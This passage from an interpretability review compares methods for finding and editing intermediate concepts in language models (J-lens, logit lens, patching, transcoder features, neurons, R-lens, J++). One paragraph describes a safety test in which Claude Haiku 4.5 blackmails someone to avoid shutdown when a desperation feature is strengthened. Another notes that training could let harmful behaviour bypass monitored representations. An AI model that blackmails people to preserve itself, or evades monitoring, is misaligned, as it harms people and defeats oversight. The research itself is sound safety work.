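Other results fit this explanation less well. The paper gives one-step factual recall as an example of automatic processing, yet performance on trivia fell sharply. Performance on translation also fell sharply, although models have had a great deal of training in it. Performance held up on finding the odd one out, although that task requires comparing several things on a basis the prompt doesn't state. The example of the botanist's nationality shows that even continuing a text isn't always automatic.

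The researchers acknowledge that they chose the language and line-length tasks because the distinction was clear there, and that they can't predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space. They also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the account would be true by definition and explain nothing.

Some of the pattern may come from the lens rather than the model. The J-lens favors signals that persist across tokens, but a running character count changes with every token, so the lens might miss it even if the model uses it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* suggests that researchers could modify the lens to pick up signals that last for shorter or longer stretches of text. If a modified lens found the count, and swapping it moved the line break, that would show that the model's line-breaking depends on an editable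 concept that the J-lens misses.

Researchers could test the account better by making a prediction in advance. They could train a model on the first-letter question until it became routine, then repeat the swap from the forties to the sixties. If practice makes a computation automatic, the swap should gradually stop changing the answer. The result would also matter for monitoring, because Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could reinforce a harmful behavior enough for it to bypass the J-space in the same way.

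## The same kind of edit made by other methods

Nearly all the edits so far used J-lens vectors, and the lens has known blind spots, such as number words and concepts longer than one token. If a model works out an intermediate concept on its way to an answer, researchers should be able to find and change it with other tools, and some did so before the J-lens existed. The methods differ in what they change and in how researchers find it.

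| Method | What the researcher changes | How the researcher finds it |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens swap | The amounts of two word vectors in an activation | From the average effect of activations on present and later outputs |
| Logit-lens edit | The part of an activation that scores the intermediate concept's name | From the model's own unembedding |
| Activation patching | A whole activation | By copying it from another text or another layer, without identifying a concept |
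| Feature editing | The strengths of a group of learned features | By training a second network to imitate part of the model, then labeling its features |
| Neuron editing | The output of individual units inside a layer | By tracing how much each unit contributes to the answer |

### Removing the intermediate answer

*Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studied two small open models that often contained both facts needed for a two-hop question but failed to combine them. Asked for the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective, a model answered "France", although the creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American. In a sample of 200 examples, the most common error, at 36 percent, was stopping after the first step, such as answering "France" when asked for the head of state of an artist's country. Shortcuts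 like the Dupin answer made up 12 percent.

When the researchers applied the logit lens to the last token of the question, the intermediate answer peaked in an earlier layer than the final answer. To find out whether the model used it, they lowered the scores of the intermediate answer's tokens to the lowest score in the vocabulary, while trying to leave all other scores unchanged:

h* = h + (v* − v)Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹.

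Here v is the list of scores that the logit lens gives for the activation h, v* is the list the researchers wanted, and W is the unembedding, with one column per token.

No activation can match v* exactly, because a vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has numbers. The formula finds the closest match. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens: "France" with the vector (1, 0), "Spain" with (0, 1) and "French" with (1, 1). We want to lower "France" by 3 and leave the others unchanged. The formula changes the activation by (−2, 1), which lowers "France" by only 2, raises "Spain" by 1 and lowers "French" by 1.

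Li and colleagues report that removing the intermediate answer in the middle layers made the correct final answer less likely. This supports the two-step account, but less strongly than the spider swap does, because many kinds of damage also make a correct answer less likely. The side effects in the example above weaken the evidence further. If the final answer's vector overlaps with the intermediate answer's, as "French" does with "France", the edit lowers the final answer directly.

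The team also tried to repair failures. To name the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian soccer player, the model must identify the sport and then its home country. "The home country of association football" requires only the second step. The team ran both questions and copied the output of one attention component at a time from the one-step question into the two-step question. Copying in layers 18 and 19 helped most. Both questions have the same answer, England, so the copied output may simply have contained "England".

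Li and colleagues' next step partly answers this objection. They used the easy question to make a small permanent change to the model's weights at the same place. They report that the change also corrected other two-hop questions with the same first step. If those questions have different final answers, a stored "England" couldn't explain the improvement.

### Giving the model more layers

An edit can also reuse an activation from the same question instead of importing one from another text. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) describes back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position. The model then processes it through some of its layers a second time. If the model fails a question because it finds the intermediate concept too late to look up a fact about it, the second pass may correct the answer.

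The researchers tried back-patching at the end of the words describing the intermediate entity and at the end of the whole question. At the first position, it worked best with activations from lower layers, where the model seems to resolve the first hop. At the end of the question, it worked best with activations from upper layers, where the model resolves the second hop. In the LLaMA models, back-patching at the end of the question corrected more answers, so the second hop may fail more often.

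I find the pattern across layers more convincing than the rescues. LLaMA 2 13B has 40 layers, which allows 780 combinations of a later and an earlier layer. With that many attempts, a few edits could produce the right answer by luck, but luck wouldn't explain why edits at the two positions tend to succeed at different layers.

Newer work mostly complicates this account. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as showing that models often retrieve the intermediate entity correctly but don't use it in higher layers. This failure differs from retrieving the entity too late, and replacing the entity wouldn't help if later layers don't use it.

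*Layer-Order Inversion* casts doubt on whether the steps happen in order. It examines questions with up to four hops using Patchscopes, which copies an activation into another prompt and lets the model write out what the activation contains. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to a four-hop question was readable at the end of the question from layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate entity was readable at its usual position only from layer 5.6. If the model resolved one hop after another, the intermediate entity would be readable first.

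The paper suggests that the model recalls many associated facts early and selects among them later. It also reports an experiment that copied activations from a run with a corrupted question into a normal run, and concludes that early recall affects the answer, particularly in weaker models and for questions with more hops. Readings from such early layers are noisy, though, and the model may not use concepts in the order they become readable. Two-hop questions showed no such inversion, so the finding doesn't conflict with the timing results for Claude, but it suggests that longer questions may not work like the spider question.

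Patching from another text can also bring in the answer itself. This risk is easy to see in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs* (Almeida, Zhu and Ning, 2026), which replaced one noun's activation with another's. For example, putting the activation for "bagel" into a sentence about the color of a cherry should raise the score of "brown", but that activation may already contain "brown". The paper compared which layers had the largest effects in six open models and found that specific concepts came before general ones in 61 to 78 percent of cases.

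The researchers took each noun from a sentence describing it. "Bagel" came from a sentence about round bread with a hole, with no mention of color. But another example takes "turmeric" from "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric", and the expected new answer is "yellow". Attention could have carried "yellow" to the last word before the researchers copied it.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

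The experiment most similar to the spider experiment is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". They wanted to know whether it had worked out "Texas" on the way or simply memorized a connection between Dallas and Austin.

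Each neuron in a layer computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result back. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to produce the neurons' outputs using 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. A transcoder imitates a computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation. The model with the transcoder in place of its neurons is called a replacement model.

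The replacement model doesn't match Haiku exactly, so for each text the researchers add error terms that make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these terms, but their size shows how much of the computation the features fail to explain. The researchers also copy Haiku's attention patterns for each text instead of modeling how attention works.

With attention and errors held fixed, the effects of features on one another can be added together. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 2, and each unit of it adds 1.5 to a "Texas" feature, for a contribution of 3. If everything else contributes 1, "Texas" has a strength of 4, and three quarters of that comes from "Dallas". Tracing contributions back from the answer gives an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the links show how much each feature contributes to the next. The researchers removed the weak links, looked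 at the texts on which each remaining feature was active, and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

In the graph for the Dallas question, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated a group the researchers called "say a capital". Both paths led to "say Austin". Another path went from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through "Texas", so Haiku apparently worked out the state and used a shortcut at the same time.

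The graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer in a different way from Haiku, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers tested it by editing the feature groups in Haiku itself. They had settled the groups and their labels before measuring any effects.

The researchers first suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku gave completions that weren't capitals. Haiku thus seems to represent the place and the kind of answer separately, then combine them near the end of its computation.

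To get another state's features for the swap, the researchers built a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had "California" features where the first graph had "Texas" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the original Dallas sentence and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The researchers also swapped in features for other places. Places that weren't US states required stronger injections before the answer changed, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into a computation about states. Adjusting the strength makes this experiment less strict than the 50-question J-lens test, which used one fixed strength and counted every failure. If researchers can increase the strength until the answer changes, a success shows only that the features can control the answer at some strength.

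Suppressing a concept with negative values also makes it difficult to judge how strong the shortcut is. Suppose "Texas" normally adds 4 points to the score of "Austin", and the shortcut, a direct path from "Dallas", adds 2. Setting "Texas" to zero leaves "Austin" with 2 points. Setting it to minus its normal strength gives −4 + 2 = −2, so the edit cancels the shortcut too. "Sacramento" then easily outscores "Austin", whether the shortcut was weak or strong.

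Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes Haiku as combining independent facts instead of repeating a memorized answer. The swap is good evidence that Haiku combines facts. But the summary goes further than the paper itself in ruling out memorization, because the paper reports a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

When researchers edit transcoder features, they apply the edit up to a chosen layer and hold everything before that layer at its edited value. Direct effects within this range match the graph by construction, so only the effects on later features, and especially on the answer, can contradict the hypothesis. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider the change in the model's output the most important check.

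Anthropic's researchers report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. They also report that understanding a single graph took a few hours of human work. The one swap to Sacramento is an existence proof, like the original spider edit, and gives little evidence of how often Haiku answers this way.

The same paper contains a rhyme experiment that bears on the "morning light" couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them there made the second line end in "habit", and adding a "green" feature made it end in "green". The edit had no effect at any other position. This is better evidence of planning than the change from "fight" to "light", because if the feature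 only made the word "green" more likely, adding it closer to the end of the line should have worked at least as well. The team found such planned words in only about half of the poems it examined.

### One neuron or many

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether neurons are too muddled to interpret, in which case researchers would need learned features to find "Texas". They looked for the Dallas steps directly in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They traced 257 neurons that substantially influenced the answer and picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into the same six groups that the earlier work had found in Haiku.

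They then multiplied each group's activity by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the top answer in a way that fit its label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. The main weakness is that people chose the neurons, the groups and the one strength reported for each group. Some neurons also fit their group loosely. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds mainly to words ending in "un". *ADAG* (2026), from the same research team, automates the tracing, grouping and labeling, and applies them to the full set of questions about capitals.

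Arora and colleagues varied the strength of a single neuron, the most influential "say a capital" neuron, between zero and twice its normal value. In most of the 50 questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

The "say a capital" neuron affects which kind of answer the model gives, not whether it has stored the fact that Austin is the capital. When the model answers "Texas", it has stopped at the first step, as the models in the 2024 study often did. This result therefore doesn't contradict *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 23, 2026), which found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

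Many neurons can contribute to the same fact because the residual stream adds up their outputs. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.4 units of "Texas", for a total of 4. Switching off one leaves 3.6 units, and the answer probably stays the same. Editing the "Texas" direction changes all 4 units at once. A concept can therefore be easy to edit as a direction even if no single neuron matters much. If editing one neuron doesn't change the answer, that doesn't show that the model doesn't use the neuron's output.

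Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons mix unrelated concepts less than they appear to. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. When they looked at what each neuron adds, they found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. The neurons behind a fact also generally represented concepts related to it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) treat a neuron as a ready-made steering vector that is active only in certain contexts, and report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do.

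These results aren't entirely independent support for the J-lens, because the researchers used the lens to read the neurons' outputs. Still, they tested the readings by switching neurons off and by moving the outputs to other layers, where the outputs mostly kept the same meaning.

Researchers disagree about how many neurons matter at once. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study networks directly, without learned features. His colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire followed with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). When they kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of the neuron activations they tested in an open Qwen model, its prediction loss rose by just 2.9 percent.

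inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in 23 open models. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the *number* needed rose about twentyfold. For someone who wants to edit a fact, the number is probably more important than the share.

A model can also lose much of a particular ability while its average loss rises only slightly. When Gurnee and colleagues removed ten J-lens vectors at each position, Claude still continued ordinary text fluently but could answer almost no two-hop questions. I would want to see how the reduced Qwen model answers the Dallas question before concluding that the discarded activations don't matter for that question.

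### Which features change an answer

With learned features, too, finding a concept inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe an example in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, which the company presents as preliminary work. When a Claude model was asked for the color of grass, it activated two features that both appeared to represent "green". They were active on similar texts, sat in similar layers, and favored words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

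The two features behaved differently because they influence different later features. The one that had seemed inactive mostly fed into features for writing colors as hexadecimal codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. The other fed into features for naming colors, including one for saying "green". When the researchers tested this by asking for the hex value of green, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. As with "Spanish" in the passage experiment, whether each feature affected the answer depended on the question.

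To see whether such connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given question when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to do this, and scored the position of the correct one as

(rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1).

If the correct feature comes second out of four, the score is 1/3. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

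| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts on which it is most active | 0.457 |
| Those texts, plus the words it directly favors | 0.446 |
| Those texts, plus the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The first row is the most striking to me. Researchers usually label features from the texts that activate them, but a strong language model given only those texts did little better than chance at finding the feature that mattered. The groups were deliberately difficult because their features looked alike, and ten groups are too few to say how much the connections help. But even with all the information, the ranking was far from perfect, so researchers still have to suppress a feature to find out what it does.

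The choice of feature can greatly affect the result of a safety test. The same researchers compared several features related to desperation in a scenario where Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one was connected to features for acting on desperation rather than talking about it, and it was the only one that led to blackmail when they strengthened it. If they had tried one of the others first, they might have concluded that desperation has no effect on this behavior.

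### Where the methods agree and clash

The main result of the Dallas experiments held in Haiku and Llama, with learned features and with neurons. Researchers found a representation of the state between the city and the capital, and changing it made the model name the capitals of other states. The J-lens swaps show the same for other Claude models and for many more questions. Since three ways of dividing up a model's computation revealed the same intermediate step, the step is unlikely to be an artifact of the methods.

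However, the evidence is less independent than it sounds, because Arora and colleagues used the same question as Lindsey and colleagues and looked for groups that the latter had already described. Most of the successful edits also concern countries, states and capitals, the category where J-lens swaps work best, so the agreement shows much less about antonyms, small numbers or four-hop questions.

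The methods differ most in how they divide the computation into parts. In neuron editing, "Texas" is the sum of many small contributions; in feature editing, it is a group of features that someone assembled by hand; and with the J-lens, it is a single named vector. All three descriptions can be true at once, since each kind of edit changes the same residual stream. But the measured size of an edit depends on which description is used, so no one can yet say whether a normal-strength swap in one method matches a normal-strength swap in another.

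Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it has since shifted away from its long-term project of breaking models down into components, toward research that can help with safety work within about 18 months.

Attribution graphs remain useful because they can reveal a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that a successful J-lens swap would not show.

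## Replications on open models and revisions of the lens

Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models, so outsiders can't rerun the spider-to-ant swap, but they can repeat the method on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic published its code for fitting the lens, and the public collection *Jacobian Lens* provides lenses already fitted with it. The original success rates have held up fairly well in the closest replication, but it is less clear that the successes mean the same thing in other models.

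### The closest repeat

Wang and Reid reran eleven experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B and on two much smaller models that reuse their layers, Huginn and Ouro. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times on each text. They fitted each lens on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, the same amount of text as for Claude, though their passages came from Wikipedia. In Qwen, they made the swaps at every token position in layers 24 to 48 of 64.

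| | Claude | Qwen 3.6 27B | Ouro 2.6B | Huginn 3.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions: swap gives the predicted answer | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Two-hop questions: correct without an edit | Nearly all | 63% | 48% | 28% |
| One edit applied to many questions (192 swaps) | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |

In Qwen, 47 of 90 swaps succeeded (52 percent), which is compatible with a true rate of about 42 to 62 percent. This is a good match for Claude, given that Qwen could answer only 57 of the 90 questions before the swaps.

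Of the 192 swaps in Ouro, 33 of 48 succeeded between countries, 24 of 48 between animals, 16 of 48 between months, and none of 48 between number words. Huginn and Claude also scored zero on number words.

Doubling the strength of the edit helped in Claude but cut Ouro's successful swaps from 73 to 14. Many of Ouro's failures therefore can't be due to edits that were too weak.

Ouro can also undo a swap. When Wang and Reid edited only the second of its four passes, the swap succeeded 21 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent when they edited every pass from the second onward. In the failed cases, the new answer typically rose to seventh place by the end of the second pass, then fell to 44th while the original answer returned to first, because the later passes recomputed the concept from the text. The edit's temporary effect would not be visible from the final answer alone.

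Wang and Reid reproduced Claude's success rate on Qwen but not the timing evidence that made that rate persuasive, which is a serious gap. In Nanda's experiment on the same Qwen model, described earlier, swapping the answer worked better throughout than swapping the intermediate concept. Wang and Reid didn't compare the two swaps, so some of their 47 successes may come from a concept vector that carries part of the answer.

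### Dallas in a small model

The swap from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a single demonstration. Zahedi and colleagues tried this kind of swap on many questions in Gemma 3 4B, the model in which *J-Space* had read "spiders" from the middle layers without trying to change it. They wrote 46 questions about the capital of the state containing an American city and 51 about the capital of the country containing a city elsewhere. They kept only the questions Gemma answered correctly, which were 25 from the first set and 30 from the second.

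They then edited the activation at the city's name in one layer, removing the "Texas" component and adding four times as much of "California". The model named the new state's capital in 92 percent of 40 pairs and the new country's capital in 98 percent, about as often as when they copied in the entire activation from a question about another city. With logit-lens vectors, the rates were 38 and 25 percent, and random edits never worked. These rates aren't comparable with Claude's 70 percent, because the edits were four times the normal strength and each rate comes from the best layer.

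Gemma apparently looks up the capital using the state stored at "Dallas" and makes little use of the copy at the last word of the question. "Texas" was also readable at that last word from layer 23, before "Austin" appeared there at layer 26, which is the order we would expect if the model used this copy to find the capital. But swapping the state there gave the new capital in at most 8 percent of the American pairs, and on the Dallas question the model answered "California".

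The swap worked 98 percent of the time on the questions about other countries. Yet in 77 percent of those questions, the capital became readable at the last word no later than the country did, as it would if the model had memorized which capital goes with which city. A strong edit can apparently make a model use the country to find the capital even where it may normally go straight from the city to the capital.

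### Edits that reach too far

*JLence*, a reimplementation on four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, tested whether replacing France with China inside a model has little effect on the model's answers about Germany, as it should.

The swap worked. In Gemma 2 9B, it changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Mandarin, the continent to Asia and the currency to the renminbi. But when the question was about Germany, the same edit gave Beijing a probability of 72 percent, compared with 58 percent for Berlin before the edit. It also displaced Berlin in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Qwen 2.5 7B was the only model in which Beijing remained unlikely, at about half a percent.

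Overlapping vectors would explain this. If an activation for "Germany" contains some of the pattern for "France" because both are European countries, the swap turns that part into "China". The edit in Gemma would then be closer to replacing any European country with China than to replacing only France. Either edit would give the expected answers to questions about France, so the Germany question is a valuable control.

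*JLence* also failed to reproduce Claude's selectivity. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the stated language, but the models also continued the Spanish passage in French, which Claude did not do. Gurnee and colleagues had edited only the question's tokens. An edit that also covers the passage could produce this difference even if the models work the same way. In another test on Gemma 2 9B, removing 40 J-space directions cut the reasoning score by 36 percent, but removing 40 random directions cut it by 32 percent.

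The lens used for that ablation may be poor. The published command averages over eight fragments of 16 tokens, or 128 tokens in all, to fit the model into a laptop's memory. The original average used a thousand times as many tokens. Wang and Reid found a specific effect with a better lens and a larger model. When they removed ten J-lens vectors at each position in Qwen 3.6 27B, the model still gave 64 percent of its correct answers, compared with 97 percent after they removed ten vectors for random words. The damage was much milder than in Claude, whose accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. But Wang and Reid's questions named the concept in the prompt, so they were probably easier to answer after the vectors were removed.

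### The failure on GPT-2

The most discouraging result comes from a small independent test on GPT-2, a family of models from 2019. The test measured how highly the J-lens and the logit lens each ranked the token the model would go on to predict. The J-lens did worse in all 11 layers compared in the smallest version, and in 22 of 23 layers in the next size up. It also did worse at predicting the next few tokens of the text, which is harder to excuse because its average includes effects on later positions.

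This is a failure of readout in an experiment that involved no concept swaps. Predicting the next token is also a poor test of a lens meant to show intermediate concepts. Wang and Reid found that the J-lens in the middle layers of Qwen 3.6 27B agreed with the model's final prediction only 2 percent of the time, yet still picked out "Italy" when the model was given a riddle about a boot-shaped country. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

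The way the lens was estimated also affected the results. Increasing the number of passages from 30 to 150 made little difference, but leaving the first 32 positions of each passage out of the average improved the typical rank in early layers about twentyfold, from roughly 8,300th to 400th. The J-lens still did worse in the comparison after this change.

Model size probably explains part of the result. On the same kind of measure, *JLence* found that the logit lens did about as well as the J-lens in the middle layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In the 7B version, the J-lens agreed with the model's prediction 11 percent of the time at layer 19, compared with 3 percent for the logit lens.

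Small models do respond to J-lens vectors, however. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes steering in 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's vector near the middle of the model made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100 percent of words. In the exception, Qwen 3 8B, the rate was 52 percent at that depth but 99 percent for edits closer to the output. Making a model say the vector's word is an easy, nearly circular test, but the results rule out the idea that the vectors are meaningless below some large size.

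### How far a nudge reaches

A concept that a model "holds in mind" should affect text well beyond the next word. In *J-space, open models*, Elie tested this on six open models by measuring how strongly a small change at one token affects the output a given number of tokens later. An AI agent ran the experiments almost autonomously and wrote most of the article, and Elie claims no expertise in the field, so the numbers need an independent check.

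The project did catch an important error of its own. In passages of 128 tokens, the effect of a change in the middle layers barely faded between 12 and 96 tokens, as if the model were storing it. But the measurement at 96 tokens could use only changes to the first 30 or so tokens, and early positions may be unusual. In passages of 4,096 tokens, the plateau disappeared. In one Qwen model, the effect at 96 tokens was 26 percent of the effect at 12, compared with 56 percent in the shorter passages. Beyond 96 tokens, it kept shrinking by about the same factor each time the distance doubled.

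This matters little for the spider question, where the concept has to carry across only a few words. But it weakens the idea of a store that keeps concepts at a constant strength, at least for changes averaged over ordinary text.

There is less evidence on when editable concepts form during training. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* measures random directions, not named concepts, at 24 points in an open model's training. These measurements can show when the model's later layers stop changing much, but not when researchers could first swap "spider" for another concept. Wang and Reid looked at one late stage, extra training on about 8.3 million reasoning and chat examples. Ouro's rate on the 192 swaps fell from 38 to 35 percent, so this training did little to change how the concepts respond to edits.

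### Three explanations for a failed swap

A failed swap could mean that the model is too weak to use an intermediate concept, that the lens vector is wrong, or that the model doesn't answer in the way the experiment requires. These explanations predict different results in other tests.

| Explanation | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| The model is too weak | It gets many of the questions wrong without an edit, and copying in the entire activation for another concept doesn't help |
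| The lens vector is wrong | Copying the entire activation works, and a better vector or another layer makes the swap work |
| The model answers another way | It gets the questions right, and vectors known to be good still fail to change the answer or work no earlier than an answer swap |

Huginn fits the first row. It answered only 25 of 90 two-hop questions correctly, so there was often no two-step computation to redirect. Size alone doesn't predict performance well, though, because Ouro has fewer parameters than Huginn and did much better.

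Antonyms in Gemma 3 4B fit the second row, since copying the activation worked and the swap didn't. The number words probably belong there too, because Claude, Ouro and Huginn have little in common except the lens, and none produced a success. Copying entire activations for number words would settle whether they do.

Nanda's result on Qwen is the best candidate for the third row, but only for easy questions such as those about capitals. *JLence*'s failures can't be assigned to any row yet, because the models were small and at least one lens was crude. Repeating the Germany check on Gemma 2 9B with a well-fitted lens would take little work, and if Berlin still turned into Beijing, poor estimation would no longer be a good explanation for the failure.

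As a further explanation, Wang and Reid argue that the lens can't detect a concept that isn't currently affecting the next token, because the lens consists entirely of effects on the output. This seems too strong. The lens is an average over other texts, fixed before the model processes the prompt, so its vector for "spider" is the same whether or not the concept is affecting the next token. It would miss a concept with no current effect only if the model stored that concept in a different direction.

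Their measurements seem to reflect the readout method at least as much as the models. When they measured how many words from a list each model held at once, Qwen scored 0.7 and the tiny Ouro 2.4, against about 25 for Claude. Counting differently with the same lens raised Qwen's score to 2.0 and Ouro's to 4.9.

### The R-lens: changing how credit flows back

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) suggests that the J-lens's failures in early layers occur because the lens uses a linear approximation for many nonlinear steps, and early layers have the most steps remaining.

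In August 2026, Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and Neel Nanda proposed a remedy, the R-lens, in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. To compute a Jacobian, a program starts at the output and works backward, multiplying by the slope of each step. The R-lens replaces three of these slopes without changing the model's ordinary computation.

- **Rescaling.** Before each part of a layer, the model rescales the activation to a standard size. Take (3, 4), which has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Doubling it to (6, 8) gives (0.6, 0.8) again, so the true slope in the activation's own direction is zero, and a concept that dominates the activation gets no credit. The R-lens treats the 5 as a constant, so the slope becomes 1/5.
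- **Curved units.** Many models pass each number z through the function z × σ(z), where σ(z) lies between 0 and 1. At z = −2, σ is 0.12 and the output is −0.24, but the true slope is −0.09. The R-lens uses 0.12, which multiplied by −2 gives exactly the output.
- **Products.** Where a layer multiplies two numbers, such as 3 × 2 = 6, slope times input gives 6 for each of them, or 12 in total. The R-lens halves both slopes, so that the credit adds up to 6.

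The result now divides credit for the output among the model's inputs, rather than measuring the effect of a small change. It may be better for finding a concept without being better for editing it.

The R-lens finds concepts in earlier layers than the J-lens. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. This advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models tested. An early "Japan" could be just an association with sushi, so Blank and colleagues also removed the intermediate concept's vector on 30 two-hop questions. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens vector lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens vector. Blank and colleagues did not report experiments that swapped one concept for another.

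The published *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* for eight open models use only 25 passages per lens. Both lenses had the same data, so the comparison is fair at that size, but the J-lens might narrow the gap if it used the usual thousand passages.

### Better readouts, similar swaps

Gong and colleagues made the only direct comparison of the two lenses on swaps, using their method for multi-token concepts. A "clean swap" puts the new answer among the model's ten most likely outputs and pushes the old one out.

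| Model | Concept found, J-lens | Concept found, R-lens | Clean swaps, J-lens | Clean swaps, R-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 61.9% | 38.2% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.4% | 52.6% | 44.2% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 31.5% | 55.7% | 41.9% | 43.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.1% | 40.3% | 15.7% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.5% | 61.8% | 59.0% | 59.4% |

The R-lens found the concept 15 to 24 percentage points more often, but its effect on swaps ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6. Most of the improvement in finding concepts seems to come from detecting the first fragment of a concept's name, such as "black" for "black hole". When the researchers supplied the right concept as a candidate, neither lens was consistently better at ranking it.

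This is a limited test of R-lens vectors as editing tools, because the lens mainly served to adapt Concept Lens vectors to other layers. The table adds to the evidence about model size, because Qwen 3.6 27B had by far the fewest clean swaps, fewer even than a Llama model less than a third its size.

### The J++ lens: leaving out the noise

In October 2026, Anthropic described a further revision, the J++ lens, from a project led by Kola Ayonrinde. The J-lens gives every token position in its training text equal weight, although some positions have very noisy slopes. Suppose strengthening a pattern raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 at each of 90 positions, but the average effect at 10 noisy positions is −4. The overall average is (45 − 40) / 100 = 0.05, so the pattern seems almost unrelated to spiders.

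The J++ lens first sorts the activations at each layer into clusters of similar ones, then fits a separate Jacobian J_k to each cluster k. It combines them with learned weights w_k:

J₊₊ = Σ w_k J_k.

In practice, the weights mostly remove the clusters that give poor readouts. In the example, dropping the noisy ten restores the slope of 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues had found that using medians made little difference, which would make sense if the noise comes from whole groups of positions.

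The new lens also adopts the R-lens's slopes and filters out meaningless tokens after the readout. Anthropic reports that it reveals intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens, but calls the work preliminary. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) already uses the new lens to study how to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers.

Anthropic's account gives no results for swaps, and not every improvement to the lens would affect them. Filtering a list of words makes it easier to read but leaves the vectors unchanged. The clusters could have given "flat" one vector for tires and another for music, but the final lens merges them into a single table per layer, which still has only one vector for each word. Swapping number words would be a good first test, because if J++ vectors turned some of the 48 failures into successes, the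 earlier zeros would have been due to the lens.

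## Edits that give the predicted answer for the wrong reason

A better lens may make more swaps succeed, but an edit can produce the predicted answer through a mechanism the model never uses on ordinary text. Researchers have built networks small enough to check by hand in which this happens, and have reported similar cases in GPT-2.

### Patching a dormant direction

Suppose an activation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the output is x₂. Ordinary inputs produce only two activations, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). These differ only in x₁, which has no effect on the output, so the output is 0 for both.

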